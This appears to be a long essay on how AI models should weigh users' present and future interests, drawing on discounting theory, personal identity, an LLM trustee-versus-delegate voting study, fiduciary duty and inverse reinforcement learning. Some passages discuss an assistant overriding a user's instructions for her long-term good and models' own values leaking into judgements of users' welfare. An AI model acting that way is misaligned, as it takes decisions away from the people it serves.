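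If Alice had considered the same three options a year earlier, β would have reduced the value of all of them equally and she would have chosen the treatment herself. She would never have chosen the pension over the treatment. An economist who recommends the treatment can therefore appeal to a judgement that Alice makes at other times. A neutralist who recommends the pension disagrees with her at every time and has to claim that her steady discounting is also irrational. The long-run criterion can also contradict her only when some cost or benefit is immediate. If the choice were only between the treatment and the pension, it would give the same answer as she does.

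The result depends heavily on δ. If Alice's δ were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the pension would score 16.3 by the long-run criterion and the treatment 13.6, so the economist would agree with the neutralist. An assistant that used this criterion would need a good estimate of δ.

### Why the long-run self should have authority

The long-run criterion sides with Alice's earlier judgement over her present one, and some economists doubt that this is justified. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe Norma, who prefers salad for lunch when she decides in advance but pizza when lunchtime comes. The same model fits two opposite explanations of her behaviour. The usual explanation is that present bias distorts her choice at lunchtime. The other is that people are happiest living in the moment and over-intellectualise when they plan. The model can't show which of her choices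 is the mistake.

Bernheim and Taubinsky would set aside a person's choice only if there is evidence that she misunderstood her options. They think such evidence exists for addiction. Addictive substances disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so the addict's brain overestimates the coming reward when those cues appear. There is no comparable evidence that people misunderstand pizza. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that economists who favour the long-run criterion may be guilty of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their own values on everyone else. Ericson and Laibson have introduced "present-focused preferences" as a more neutral term for a broad class of models that includes present bias.

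Asking Norma which of her choices should count would not settle the matter, because she has to answer before lunch, from the perspective whose authority is in doubt. The waiting period that Alice might set for cancelling her diet instructions has the same problem, because she sets it in advance.

O'Donoghue and Rabin defend the long-run view mainly because it has far more support within a person's life. They considered a stricter test, which ranks one course of action above another only if it is better from the person's viewpoint at every date. They rejected this test as too demanding because it often fails to rank two courses even when her viewpoint differs at only one date. The two tests also agree more often than one might expect. Caliendo and Findley's *Commitment and Welfare* (2014) found that judging by the earliest self is consistent with the stricter test once the number of decision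 dates passes a threshold, which can be as low as three.

This defence works well for the dentist, where the loss builds up over many delays. It works less well for a single lunch, because Norma's lunchtime self eats the meal and it is unclear why it should matter how many days she thought about it. Without evidence of error, Bernheim and Taubinsky would count both Norma's advance and lunchtime judgements and accept that the answer is sometimes indeterminate. Suppose that in advance she would choose pizza over salad only if it came with at least 74 cents, and at lunchtime she would choose salad over pizza only if it came with at least 49 cents. Salad plus 50 cents is then better for her than pizza by both judgements. An assistant could look for options like that, such as a salad she likes enough to choose at lunchtime.

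### Psychological connectedness

Counting later benefits in full also assumes that the person who receives them is the same person in the way that matters. Parfit challenges this by claiming that people may care less about a future to which they have fewer psychological connections, such as memories, intentions they later carry out, and lasting beliefs and values.

Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives an example in which she can spend $100 on dinner tomorrow or invest it and buy a jet ski in thirty-four years. On Parfit's view, her self tomorrow deserves much more of her concern than her elderly self does. Sullivan rejects this because she thinks that persisting as the same person is all or nothing, and that what people care about when they plan is whether a future person will be them.

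The philosopher Jeff McMahan supports discounting for weak connections with a case about a twenty-year-old who will die within five years unless she has a treatment. The treatment would give her about sixty good years, but it would erase all her memories and radically change her personality. McMahan expects most people to doubt that accepting it would be rational.

Podgorski answers with another medical case. Jekyll has to take a pill that will change his memory and personality for a day. He also needs a painful operation, which will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. He should clearly choose the one-hour operation. Yet if weak connections to a later self could justify giving up decades of good life, they should also justify leaving two hours of pain to the altered Jekyll. A better explanation for reluctance about McMahan's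 treatment is that the patient would lose her current projects and loved ones. That gives her a reason to protect what she values now, but no reason to care less about her later pain.

Even if connectedness justifies some discounting, it can't justify present bias. Alice's β of 0.6 cuts the weight of every later benefit by 40%, starting with the next period, but she doesn't lose 40% of her connections to herself overnight. At most, connectedness could support something like her δ, though the rate wouldn't be constant. Suppose that half of her connections fade by 10% a year and the other half by 1%. The total falls by 5.5% in the first year but by only about 1.5% a year after three decades, because most of the fast-fading connections have gone by then. Some connections also come back. A student who will spend a year as an extreme socialist and then return to his old views is more connected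 to himself at thirty than to himself next year, so on this view he should care more about the later date.

Unlike the early study that Frederick and colleagues reported, later work that Podgorski cites suggests that how connected people feel to their future selves helps explain how they discount the future. If so, some users may be impatient because they feel less connected to their future selves, though the Jekyll case suggests that this is a poor reason to neglect their future pain.

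### Desires the user will have later but rejects now

Alice now wants to be free of back pain in twenty years, and she will want that then too. But she may also come to want things that she now finds pointless or even wrong. Parfit's present-aim theory allows her to favour her current values in such cases. Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk but will later love security shows why that view is attractive.

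A neutralist can accept much of this. Most of the debate concerns pleasure and pain, which people go on caring about while their other aims change. A neutralist can give equal weight to Alice's pain at forty and at seventy without giving equal weight to her politics at those ages. An assistant's designers could be neutral between her present and future health and comfort while giving priority to the ideals she holds now. Savings are useful here because Alice can later spend them on whatever she values then.

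That division does not help with decisions that mainly concern what to value. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes deciding whether to adopt a child when his current values might favour staying childless but his values as a parent might favour adopting. He responds by treating himself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he proposes that a person should rank outcomes by a weighted average of these selves' utilities and use her current beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is.

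Suppose Nagel's young man has to choose between joining a band and taking a secure job. By his present values, the band is worth 10 and the job 2. By his values at forty, the band is worth 3 and the job 8. With equal weights, the band scores 6.5 and the job 5, so he should join the band. He should take the job only if his present values get less than about 38% of the weight.

The result then depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew lets a self's weight depend on how closely it is connected to the present self, through shared beliefs and values or because one self has benefited from another's sacrifice. He defends this by analogy with the complaint that utilitarianism alienates people from their own projects by making them count everyone's good equally. He suggests that giving all of a person's selves equal weight similarly alienates her from her present concerns, because she must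 serve selves who may not share them.

Podgorski's main criticism is that Pettigrew gives each future self a single overall weight. Utilitarianism would be just as alienating if it discounted dissimilar people and required us to give up our projects for strangers who resembled us, because our own projects would still lose their special status. Podgorski imagines that his future self still loves philosophy but has also taken up competitive underwater hockey. He would find it odd to make sacrifices now for the hockey, but not for the philosophy. A single weight can't capture that difference. A better model would weight each concern separately. It would be harder to build, but it would let an assistant give full weight to Alice's future back pain and much less to a hobby she now thinks silly.

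The averaging also requires a common scale for the values of different selves, because without one a weight of one half has no definite meaning. If we double the forty-year-old's numbers to 6 and 16, his ranking of the two options stays the same, but with equal weights the job now wins by 9 to 8.

### What equal weights do not permit

Sullivan's and Pettigrew's theories are about how a person should plan her own life. Neither implies that someone else may make her follow the plan. When the weights are equal, Alice's pension scores three times as high as her holiday, but she may still be entitled to take the holiday. To refuse her request, the assistant would need a further justification, such as her prior consent or a harm grave enough to override her authority. Pettigrew treats this as a separate problem. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he writes that philosophers have hardly considered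 what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

An assistant can still use neutral weights and leave the decision to Alice. It could mention the treatment and the pension before booking the holiday, or start from equal weights when she asks for a savings plan and gives no priorities. If it moved the bonus into her pension against her instructions, it would act as a trustee, a representative that follows its own judgement of her interests.

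## The trustee model: a designer sets the weight

A trustee assistant needs a number for how much Alice's later years count, and the simplest way to get one is for the designer to pick it. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how large language models vote on public policy when they represent imaginary Americans on these terms. They took this setting from a long argument in political theory. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. Fulay and colleagues also had chatbots in mind, because a chatbot that flatters a user's beliefs may please her today while harming her interest in knowing the truth.

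### How the experiment worked

Each model voted on behalf of the same people in two ways. As a delegate, it predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well the person would fare at different times if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned these estimates into a vote. Most research on AI representatives covers only delegates. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, examines how well personalised "digital twins" predict what individual citizens want.

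The 100 voters were synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated demographic details for each one, then wrote a biography covering work, family, health, religion and politics. There were 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents.

Ten of the policy issues had no expert consensus, among them abortion, immigration, the minimum wage and public pensions. Experts largely agree on the other five, which were carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and childhood vaccination. Each issue appeared as two opposite statements, such as that sex education should be mandatory and that it should be optional or up to parents, so a model that tends to agree with any statement will contradict itself.

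GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku cast votes. Each model also gave its own opinion of every statement, without being shown a voter, based on whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. Fulay and colleagues call this opinion the model's default and measured how often the delegate and trustee votes agreed with it.

### Two formulas with opposite scales

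In the six-period formula, the model scores the person's well-being from 0 to 100 in each of six consecutive five-year periods. If u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for years 25 to 30, the total is

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

The trustee computes this once for the policy passing and once for it failing, and votes yes only if passing has the higher total. The calculation uses exponential discounting, with α as the discount factor per five-year period. An α near 1 counts all thirty years almost equally, and an α of 0 counts only the first five.

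An α of 0.8 discounts the future less than it seems to, because it applies only once every five years. The equivalent yearly factor is 0.8^(1/5), or about 0.956, which is a discount rate of roughly 4.4% a year. The last period still gets 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the weight of the first. A designer who mistook 0.8 for a yearly factor would give a benefit 25 years away a weight of about 0.004.

The short–long formula uses only two scores for each outcome:

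U = αu_short + (1 − α)u_long.

Here α is the share of the weight given to the short term, so the symbol has opposite meanings in the two formulas. A "long-term trustee" has an α near 1 in the six-period formula, but near 0 in the short–long formula. Fulay and colleagues average results from both formulas on a single scale, which makes sense only if they first reversed α in one of them.

Even these two long-term trustees differ. With α at 1, the six-period formula is temporally neutral for thirty years and gives no weight to anything afterwards. With α at 0, the short–long formula gives no weight to the short term, which neutralists would reject as firmly as they reject impatience. Equal shares are not neutral either if the long term lasts longer. If "short" means the next five years and "long" the twenty-five after that, giving every year the same weight requires a short-term share of one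 sixth.

### Maria and Margaret

Two of the published cases show how a trustee can come to disagree with a delegate. Maria is a Republican with a management job who looks after her elderly parents, and the policy is universal healthcare. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote no. As a trustee using the short–long formula, it gave these scores:

| | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
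| Policy passes (yes) | 55 | 70 |
| Policy fails (no) | 75 | 50 |

With α as the short-term share, the totals are

yes: 55α + 70(1 − α) = 70 − 15α

no: 75α + 50(1 − α) = 50 + 25α.

The two totals are equal when 20 = 40α, or α = 0.5, so Maria's vote depends only on the time weight. The trustee votes yes if the short term gets less than half of the weight and no, as the delegate did, if it gets more. At exactly half, both totals are 62.5, and the tie counts as a no.

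The result also depends on which formula the designer chose. Suppose Maria's short-term scores describe the first five years and her long-term scores describe each of the five later five-year periods. Passing the policy is then 20 points worse for her in the first period and 20 points better in each later one. Under the six-period formula, the trustee votes yes whenever α + α² + α³ + α⁴ + α⁵ is greater than 1, which requires an α above about 0.51. That is a yearly factor of about 0.87, so a trustee who discounted Maria's future by 12% a year would still vote yes. With equal weights on all periods, yes leads by 80 points under the six-period formula but ties under the short–long formula.

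Claude begins its case for voting no with Maria's belief in fiscal conservatism and individual responsibility, but for the long term it considers only medical costs and the working hours she might lose while caring for her parents. Maria may well hold the same beliefs in thirty years. If those beliefs raised only her short-term score, a designer who lowers the weight on the short term also lowers the weight on her politics, probably without meaning to.

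The other case is Margaret, a staunch Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance and private saving. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it. The lead for yes is

35α + 50(1 − α) = 50 − 15α,

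which lies between 35 and 50 for every possible α. A trustee that cared only about the short term would vote yes, and so would one that cared only about the long term. Her vote changed because GPT-4o stopped asking what Margaret would choose and started estimating what would be good for her. The time weight had nothing to do with it.

A trustee therefore differs from a delegate in two ways. It scores welfare instead of predicting a choice, and it then weights the scores by time. Separating the two effects requires votes from a trustee that counts only the short term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delegate votes agree with the model's default 60% of the time, short-term trustee votes 70% and long-term trustee votes 80%. Then ten of the twenty points come from scoring welfare and ten from the time weight. The main figures that Fulay and colleagues report compare the delegate with the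 long-term trustee, so they combine both effects. Agreement with the default rose as they shifted weight towards the long term, so the time weight contributed something, but the whole change should not be attributed to it.

### What the votes showed

The table shows how often votes on the contested issues agreed with the model's default. The rows for groups of voters are averages over all four models.

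| | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The models' defaults on these issues lean liberal, so the long-term trustee moved Republicans' votes much further than anyone else's. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% of votes to 92%. Fulay and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the model's own defaults when it judges what is best for a voter over the long term.

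That is probably part of the explanation, but a trustee without any bias might produce a similar pattern. The gap between Democratic and Republican profiles fell from 73 points to 24, and some narrowing would be expected if people's interests differ less than their politics. An ill Republican, for example, gains about as much from free healthcare as an ill Democrat. Several of the contested policies would also give money or services to people who have little, which could explain why low-income profiles moved more than rich ones. Immigration is harder to explain this way, since it affects most voters' own welfare only weakly. The models were supposed to assess the effect on one person, but their answers were close to the ones they had given about society as a whole.

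The voting rule also exaggerates small differences in score. A policy that scores 61 against 60 gets the same yes as one that scores 90 against 40. If a model rates a policy as slightly good for almost everyone, almost every profile votes for it. A near-unanimous vote therefore shows that nearly all the scores favored the policy, but not by how much.

On the consensus issues, the long-term trustee usually came closer to expert opinion than the delegate did. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Averaged over all the consensus issues, agreement rose from 68% to 87% among Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% among low-income ones. Results varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet gained 17 points, and Claude Haiku gained 4 points. GPT-4o gained about 4 points, based on the published rates for individual statements. GPT-4o mini was further from the experts as a trustee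 than as a delegate.

These gains are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look. Across ten consensus statements and four models, the model's default matched the expert view in 39 of 40 combinations. (The exception is Claude Sonnet, which rejected both the statement that genetically modified food should be allowed and the opposite statement.) A trustee that merely drifted towards its default would therefore have drifted towards the experts too. Testing whether the trustees reasoned their way to the consensus would require issues on which a model starts out disagreeing with the experts.

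GPT-4o mini contradicted itself when statements were worded in opposite ways. As a long-term trustee, it voted to allow genetically modified food in every case and to ban it in 97% of cases. It also supported both higher tariffs and low tariffs almost every time. On the contested issues, its agreement with its own default rose on every statement it favoured and fell on nearly every statement it opposed, which suggests that it tends to score any proposal as beneficial. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores.

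Claude Haiku showed some of the same inconsistency. It voted to allow genetically modified food every time, but also voted to ban it in 86% of cases. GPT-4o was more consistent on the contested issues. Its agreement with its default on universal healthcare rose from 65% to 100%, and on the opposite statement from 65% to 95%, so its view on that issue was stable. An assistant's designer could easily run the same check by asking the model to score "move the bonus into the pension" and "keep the bonus out of the pension" separately and seeing whether it recommends both.

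Trustee and delegate votes differed more in the two larger models. Fulay and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at representing different kinds of voter, and cite earlier work in which larger models had stronger biases. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

### Limits and later evidence

A language model invented both the voters and their views, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted real people's votes or whether the trustees served real people's interests. The delegate figures may partly reflect stereotypes, because a biography that calls someone a staunch Republican makes a conservative prediction easy, while actual Republicans vary in their views. If the delegates exaggerated how partisan people are, the gap between delegates and trustees is exaggerated too.

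A delegate is fairly easy to check against the person it represents. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a researcher helped people build agents that represent their preferences about home energy, and planned to give each agent and its owner the same survey and compare the answers. This test doesn't work for a trustee, because a trustee may depart from its owner's answers. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking people whether they endorse trustee representation once they understand the trade-off.

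They also note that the issues and voters were all American, and that expert consensus is an imperfect stand-in for a good decision because it can change. They don't discuss a problem with the thirty-year horizon. Twenty of the 100 profiles described people 65 or older, who would be at least 95 by the end. With α near 1, the six-period formula counts those last years almost in full, so the model's scores have to reflect the chance that the person has died, which the instructions to the models did not mention.

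Fulay and colleagues presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, when the models were already old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. The nearest later evidence is *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines whether a model's own values shape the answers it gives users. To test the alternative explanation that the models were simply picking whatever was best for the user, the researchers had models rate how good various activities would be for a user's welfare and reputation. These ratings correlated positively with the models' own stated preferences. Where the models' selections were biased, their preferences usually explained the selections somewhat better than the welfare ratings did, but the difference was within the margin of error. The overlap is a problem for any trustee, because a model's estimate of what is good for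 Alice may partly reflect what the model favours.

A designer can't correct for this by picking a sensible α. The time weight multiplies the scores, so if the scores are biased towards the model's opinions in every period, the decision will be too, whatever the value of α. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustees could therefore concentrate decisions in the hands of the companies that supply the models. They think users should at least know when a system is weighing their long-term interests for them.

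*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, goes further in answering the charge of paternalism. Users would choose how much the system pushes back and see a short reason tied to their own stated goals, and they could override it or switch to a less insistent mode. The paper admits that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism. Still, this design would have helped Margaret. If the trustee had told her the pension scored 85 against 50, she could have answered that she opposes it on principle.

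### Time × Scope and weights above 1

Fulay and colleagues tried a range of weights without recommending one. *Beyond Short-Termism*, a forum post from 2025, proposes that AI systems should deliberately use a higher discount factor than people do. It calls the scheme Time × Scope, and its formula is

U = Σ δᵗ wᵢ vᵢ(t),

where vᵢ(t) is how well group i fares at time t, wᵢ is how much that group counts, and the sum runs over all groups and times. The groups can include the user, her community, future people and animals. The discount factor δ can exceed 1, so that later welfare counts for more than present welfare. According to the post, this would compensate for the human bias towards the present.

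The post uses a hydroelectric dam as its example. With δ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 on distant others, the AI recommends building it for the cheap energy and the jobs. With δ = 1.02 and weights of 1.4 on future people and 1.3 on animals, it recommends against building because of the ecological damage. But δ and the weights change at the same time, so the example can't show which change reversed the advice. Someone who discounts at 10% a year might still reject the dam if she cares enough about wildlife. An assistant with one user needs to separate δ from the weights on others, because concern for Alice's own old age differs from concern for future generations. The post acknowledges that the two parameters overlap, since most of the people affected in the far future are other people.

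The case for a factor above 1 is weak. Impatience distorts people's choices, but the formula uses estimates of how well people will fare, not their choices. If those estimates are accurate, a factor of 1 already removes the bias, and a higher factor adds a bias in the other direction. Neutralists object that coming sooner is no reason for a benefit to count more, and the same objection applies to coming later. With δ = 1.02, a good day for Alice fifty years from now would count about 2.7 times as much as a good day today.

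A factor above 1 also favors endless delay. Suppose the factor is 1.02 a year and Alice can take a holiday worth 10 this year or an equally good one next year. Next year's is worth 10.2 today, so the assistant advises waiting, and a year later it gives the same advice for the same reason. This can leave her without a holiday for as long as she is able to postpone it, even though the weights are exponential and therefore time-consistent. At the same factor, a benefit 250 years away counts about 141 times as much as one today, and the total over an unlimited future may be infinite.

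One reader objected that forecasts become less certain with distance. The post's author replied with a separate confidence term that shrinks over time, such as e^(−kt), and suggested ignoring outcomes more than 250 years away unless confidence in them stays above 0.15. Keeping concern and confidence separate is a good idea because a designer can then see how much each affects the weight. But the two are still multiplied together. If k is 0.03, the combined yearly factor is 1.02 × e^(−0.03), or about 0.99, so the system still discounts the future. If the estimates of welfare already allow for risk, adding the confidence term counts the same risk twice.

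### Fiduciary AI

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, doctor or investment adviser, must use their own judgement for somebody else's benefit. They owe loyalty and care to that person, whom the law calls the principal. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for building AI systems that comply with such duties. The designer first establishes the context and identifies the principals, then assesses their interests and combines them if there are several people, and finally checks the system for loyalty and care. When assessing interests, the designer considers whether the system discounts future rewards and by how much.

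The law recognises two versions of loyalty that closely match the delegate and the trustee. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the principal's directions. Under the best-interests model, the fiduciary has more discretion but must use it to serve the principal. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests model for AI, because no set of instructions fully describes what a complex system should do and because the system's design may influence what people ask for. In their modest example of best-interests loyalty, an email provider keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. This protects a later interest and barely interferes with the present request, whereas refusing Alice's food order would put the two in direct conflict.

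*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI, which leaves such systems with few obligations to act in a user's best interests. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers already owe users such duties under moral and legal principles, because they design assistants to seem attentive and so invite users to rely on them. On his account, whoever sets a system's training objectives must be loyal to users when setting them, and can breach that duty even if nobody is harmed. This would rule out choosing a time weight because it keeps people subscribing. It would also seem to require developers to tell users when an update changes the weight, but it doesn't settle what the weight should be.

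### The prudent investor rule

Benthall and Shekman look for a legal standard in the prudent investor rule, which governs how trustees manage other people's money. In their account, the rule defines a beneficiary's interests as those that modern portfolio theory recognises, so the trustee maximises risk-adjusted returns and may set aside the beneficiary's unusual preferences. For example, the trustee doesn't necessarily have to sell certain shares because a beneficiary objects to them for political reasons. They suggest that the law could develop a similar "prudent user rule" from research on addiction and well-being. Under that rule, a social media company would be negligent if it treated the time people spent on its service as proof that the service was in their interests.

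The trustee model appeals to designers because one expert standard would replace guesses about each user, but the legal rule for trustees depends on the beneficiaries' circumstances. The rule goes back to a Massachusetts case of 1830, *Harvard College v. Amory*, and many American states have since adopted a modern version. The official comments in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) call the standard objective, in the sense that a trustee must behave as other prudent trustees would in a similar situation. But a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means should take less risk than one that accumulates wealth for a rich young heir. The trustee must also consider the beneficiaries' other resources and their need for regular income, and may consider the special value that an heirloom has for them.

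Under the *Maine Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, the person who creates a trust can also expand, restrict or eliminate the prudent investor rule through the trust's terms. Alice would be both creator and beneficiary, so the closest analogy is a default standard of prudence that she can change. Under the act, a trustee's prudence also depends on the facts at the time of the decision, not on hindsight. The same test seems fair for assistants, so one that advised Alice to save shouldn't count as imprudent because she died young.

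The rule has a deeper limitation as a guide to time weights. A trustee invests to meet the purposes and payment dates set by the trust. If the trust provides an income now and a lump sum at sixty, prudence guides how the trustee invests for both. It gives much less guidance on whether the beneficiary would be better off with more money at thirty and less at sixty, which is the choice that setting a time weight involves. An AI designer can mainly borrow the law's procedure, in which a professional finds out the client's circumstances, applies a competent default and follows the client's valid changes to it.

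### Learning at one level of patience and advising at another

Benthall and Shekman also describe how a fiduciary AI might learn a person's reward function assuming she has one level of patience, then make recommendations using the same function with a higher discount factor. The AI would keep her own view of how good each outcome is but give later outcomes more weight. They compare this to an investment adviser who encourages clients to think about the long-term consequences of their spending. They also cite the behavioural economist Julia Puaschunder, who argues that a fiduciary may have a duty to correct people's inconsistent discounting and even to be more patient than they are.

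Adding patience is harder to justify than correcting inconsistency, because Alice's own earlier plans support only the correction. Adding patience is easier to defend when the system only gives advice, as Benthall and Shekman propose, because Alice can reject the advice. It would still be honest to tell her that the recommendation assumes more patience than she has.

The method also depends on getting Alice's actual patience right. Suppose she is just willing to put in 6 units of effort today for a health programme whose benefit arrives next year. If the benefit is worth h when it arrives and her discount factor is δ, then 6 = δh. A system that assumes δ = 0.6 concludes that h is 10, while one that assumes δ = 0.9 concludes that h is about 6.7. If both then advise her using a discount factor of 0.95, the first will recommend the programme for up to 9.5 units of effort, and the second for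 up to about 6.3. The first system's limit is 50% higher, even though both systems observed the same choice and used the same discount factor to advise her.

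## Learning each user's own time weights from behaviour

In the health programme example, two systems gave Alice different advice after observing the same choice, because one assumed a discount factor of 0.6 and the other 0.9. If users differ in patience, designers can address this problem by measuring each user's discount factor instead of picking one number for everybody.

Almost every view requires an estimate of the user's time weights. The long-run criterion depends on a good estimate of the user's δ. An assistant that follows present requests still needs a default for open-ended tasks, and Alice's own patience is a better default than a stranger's. An assistant is also well placed to collect the evidence, because over a year it may see hundreds of choices in which Alice puts something off, pays extra for speed or gives up an evening for a later benefit.

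AI systems can already learn some preferences from behaviour at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved route quality by 16–24%. But a car journey ends within hours, so it reveals little about how somebody weighs next year against today.

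### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, in four steps:

1. The designer describes the person's situation as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state.
2. The designer picks a behavioural model, a rule that turns any reward function into predicted behaviour.
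3. The algorithm searches for reward functions whose predictions match what the person did.
4. The assistant uses the learned reward function to choose or recommend actions in new situations.

The discount function enters at the second step. The usual behavioural model gives each action a score,

Q = reward now + δ × expected value of the state that follows,

and assumes that people usually, but not always, take the action with the higher score. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where σ sets how noisy the choices are. If σ is 1 and there are two options, a person takes the one that scores a point higher about 73% of the time. Rawat and Rust note that researchers often treat δ as known in advance, though some estimate it together with the rewards.

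Estimating δ requires more than one kind of choice. Alice's 6 units of effort for a benefit next year could have come from either an impatient person (δ = 0.6) who values the benefit at 10 or a patient one (δ = 0.9) who values it at about 6.7. A longer delay would distinguish the two. If the same benefit took two years to arrive, the impatient person would put in at most 0.6² × 10 = 3.6 units, and the patient person about 5.4.

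Present bias brings the ambiguity back. Someone with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9 who values the benefit at 11.1 would also put in 6 units of effort for the one-year delay and 5.4 for the two-year delay. Because the effort comes today in both choices, β shrinks the benefit by the same proportion each time, just as if she valued it less. To tell the two explanations apart, the assistant needs to see a choice she makes in advance. If asked today to commit to effort next year for a benefit the year after, the present-biased person would agree to 10 units and the unbiased one to only 6. An assistant that manages her calendar might see such a choice, but one that handles only spur-of-the-moment requests never will.

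### People who abandon their own plans

The standard behavioural model treats departures from a person's best plan as random noise, so it can badly misestimate how much procrastinators care about a task. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Apart from noise, the standard model predicts that people will do such a task at once or never. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns that a high probability. When she finally does the work, the standard model treats her whole delay as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began.

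Steinhardt and Evans also point out that long-term goals leave faint traces in the data. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something on day 100, a model that says she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly 99% of the time. Companies mostly hold short records of many people, and those records cover only what people do online. They may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she passes or the job she gets. (Engagement data can mislead in other ways too.)

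Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built inconsistency into their model of behaviour. Their simulated people discount hyperbolically, and either foresee that their preferences will change (sophisticated) or don't (naïve). The algorithm jointly estimates how steeply a person discounts, what they value, what they believe and how noisy their choices are.

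The test case is a person walking through a small grid of streets to find a meal. The options are a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each has one utility on arrival and another one step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. A naïve person takes the shortest route to the café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. A sophisticated person expects to give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The algorithm infers from the naïve walk either that the person's choices are very noisy or that she is naïve and values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she would have walked past the shop.

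In one test, the same person makes three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. A model that assumes her preferences are consistent over time infers that she prefers doughnuts. The model that allows for time inconsistency gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because she took the long way round to get there, as someone avoiding temptation would. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% also thought that she preferred the café.

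The match between 59% and 54% is weak support. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The 59% is also a degree of confidence, while the 54% is a share of respondents, and similar values don't show that anybody reasoned as the model did. In another experiment, people saw a single trip with no background information. Both the participants and the model then ranked false beliefs (she didn't know that the nearer doughnut shop was open) and plain preferences above temptation as explanations. Agreement with onlookers is also a limited test, since onlookers can be wrong about a person, and this person was fictional.

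The output also rests on a value judgement, temporal neutrality, because the model classifies someone as preferring the café if it gives her more total undiscounted utility. A defender of present requests could accept all the estimates and still argue that she preferred doughnuts whenever she was close to some.

### Two discount rates in one person

Evans and colleagues give each person one discount function for everything. In the forum post *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong instead imagines someone who discounts two kinds of reward at different rates. For example, using invented numbers, health might have a discount factor of 0.95 a day and the taste of burgers a factor of 0.5. Ten days ahead, a unit of health has a weight of about 0.6 and a unit of burger taste about 0.001. The person is inconsistent even though both rewards are discounted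 exponentially, because a burger regains its full weight whenever she is next to one.

Armstrong asks how one could replace such a person's preferences with a consistent set, and finds no ideal answer. If today's weights are kept fixed, a burger ten days from now still counts for only 0.001 when the day arrives, so she would almost never eat burgers. If both rewards are discounted at the same rate, she would pursue burgers in her long-term plans far more than she ever intended. A third approach starts from the way she lives and sees herself. If burgers are a quirk she is happy with, the new preferences should give her about as many as before, with less wasted effort. She should get slightly fewer if she regards them as an indulgence, and none if she regards them as a sin.

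One commenter on the post argued that freezing is correct by definition, since anyone who designs an agent today would give it today's preferences. Alice's assistant would then always use the weights she happened to have on the day she set it up. The third approach is more attractive, but it depends on something her behaviour doesn't reveal, since a person who enjoys a burger every Friday and one who regrets it have the same order history. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) raises a similar difficulty about judging the welfare of someone whose preferences have shifted. The earlier preferences seem the right standard if the person gave in to temptation, and the later ones if their circumstances changed, for example through illness or parenthood.

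### Why behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous

Even with a person's exact discount function, an algorithm can't fully recover what she values from her choices. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.6 can join a health programme that requires 6 units of effort now and brings 11 units of benefit next year. Joining is worth −6 + 0.6 × 11 = 0.6 to her. A second person with the same discount factor gets 3 units of enjoyment from the programme now and 4 units of harm next year. Joining is worth 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6 to her, so she joins exactly as often as the first person.

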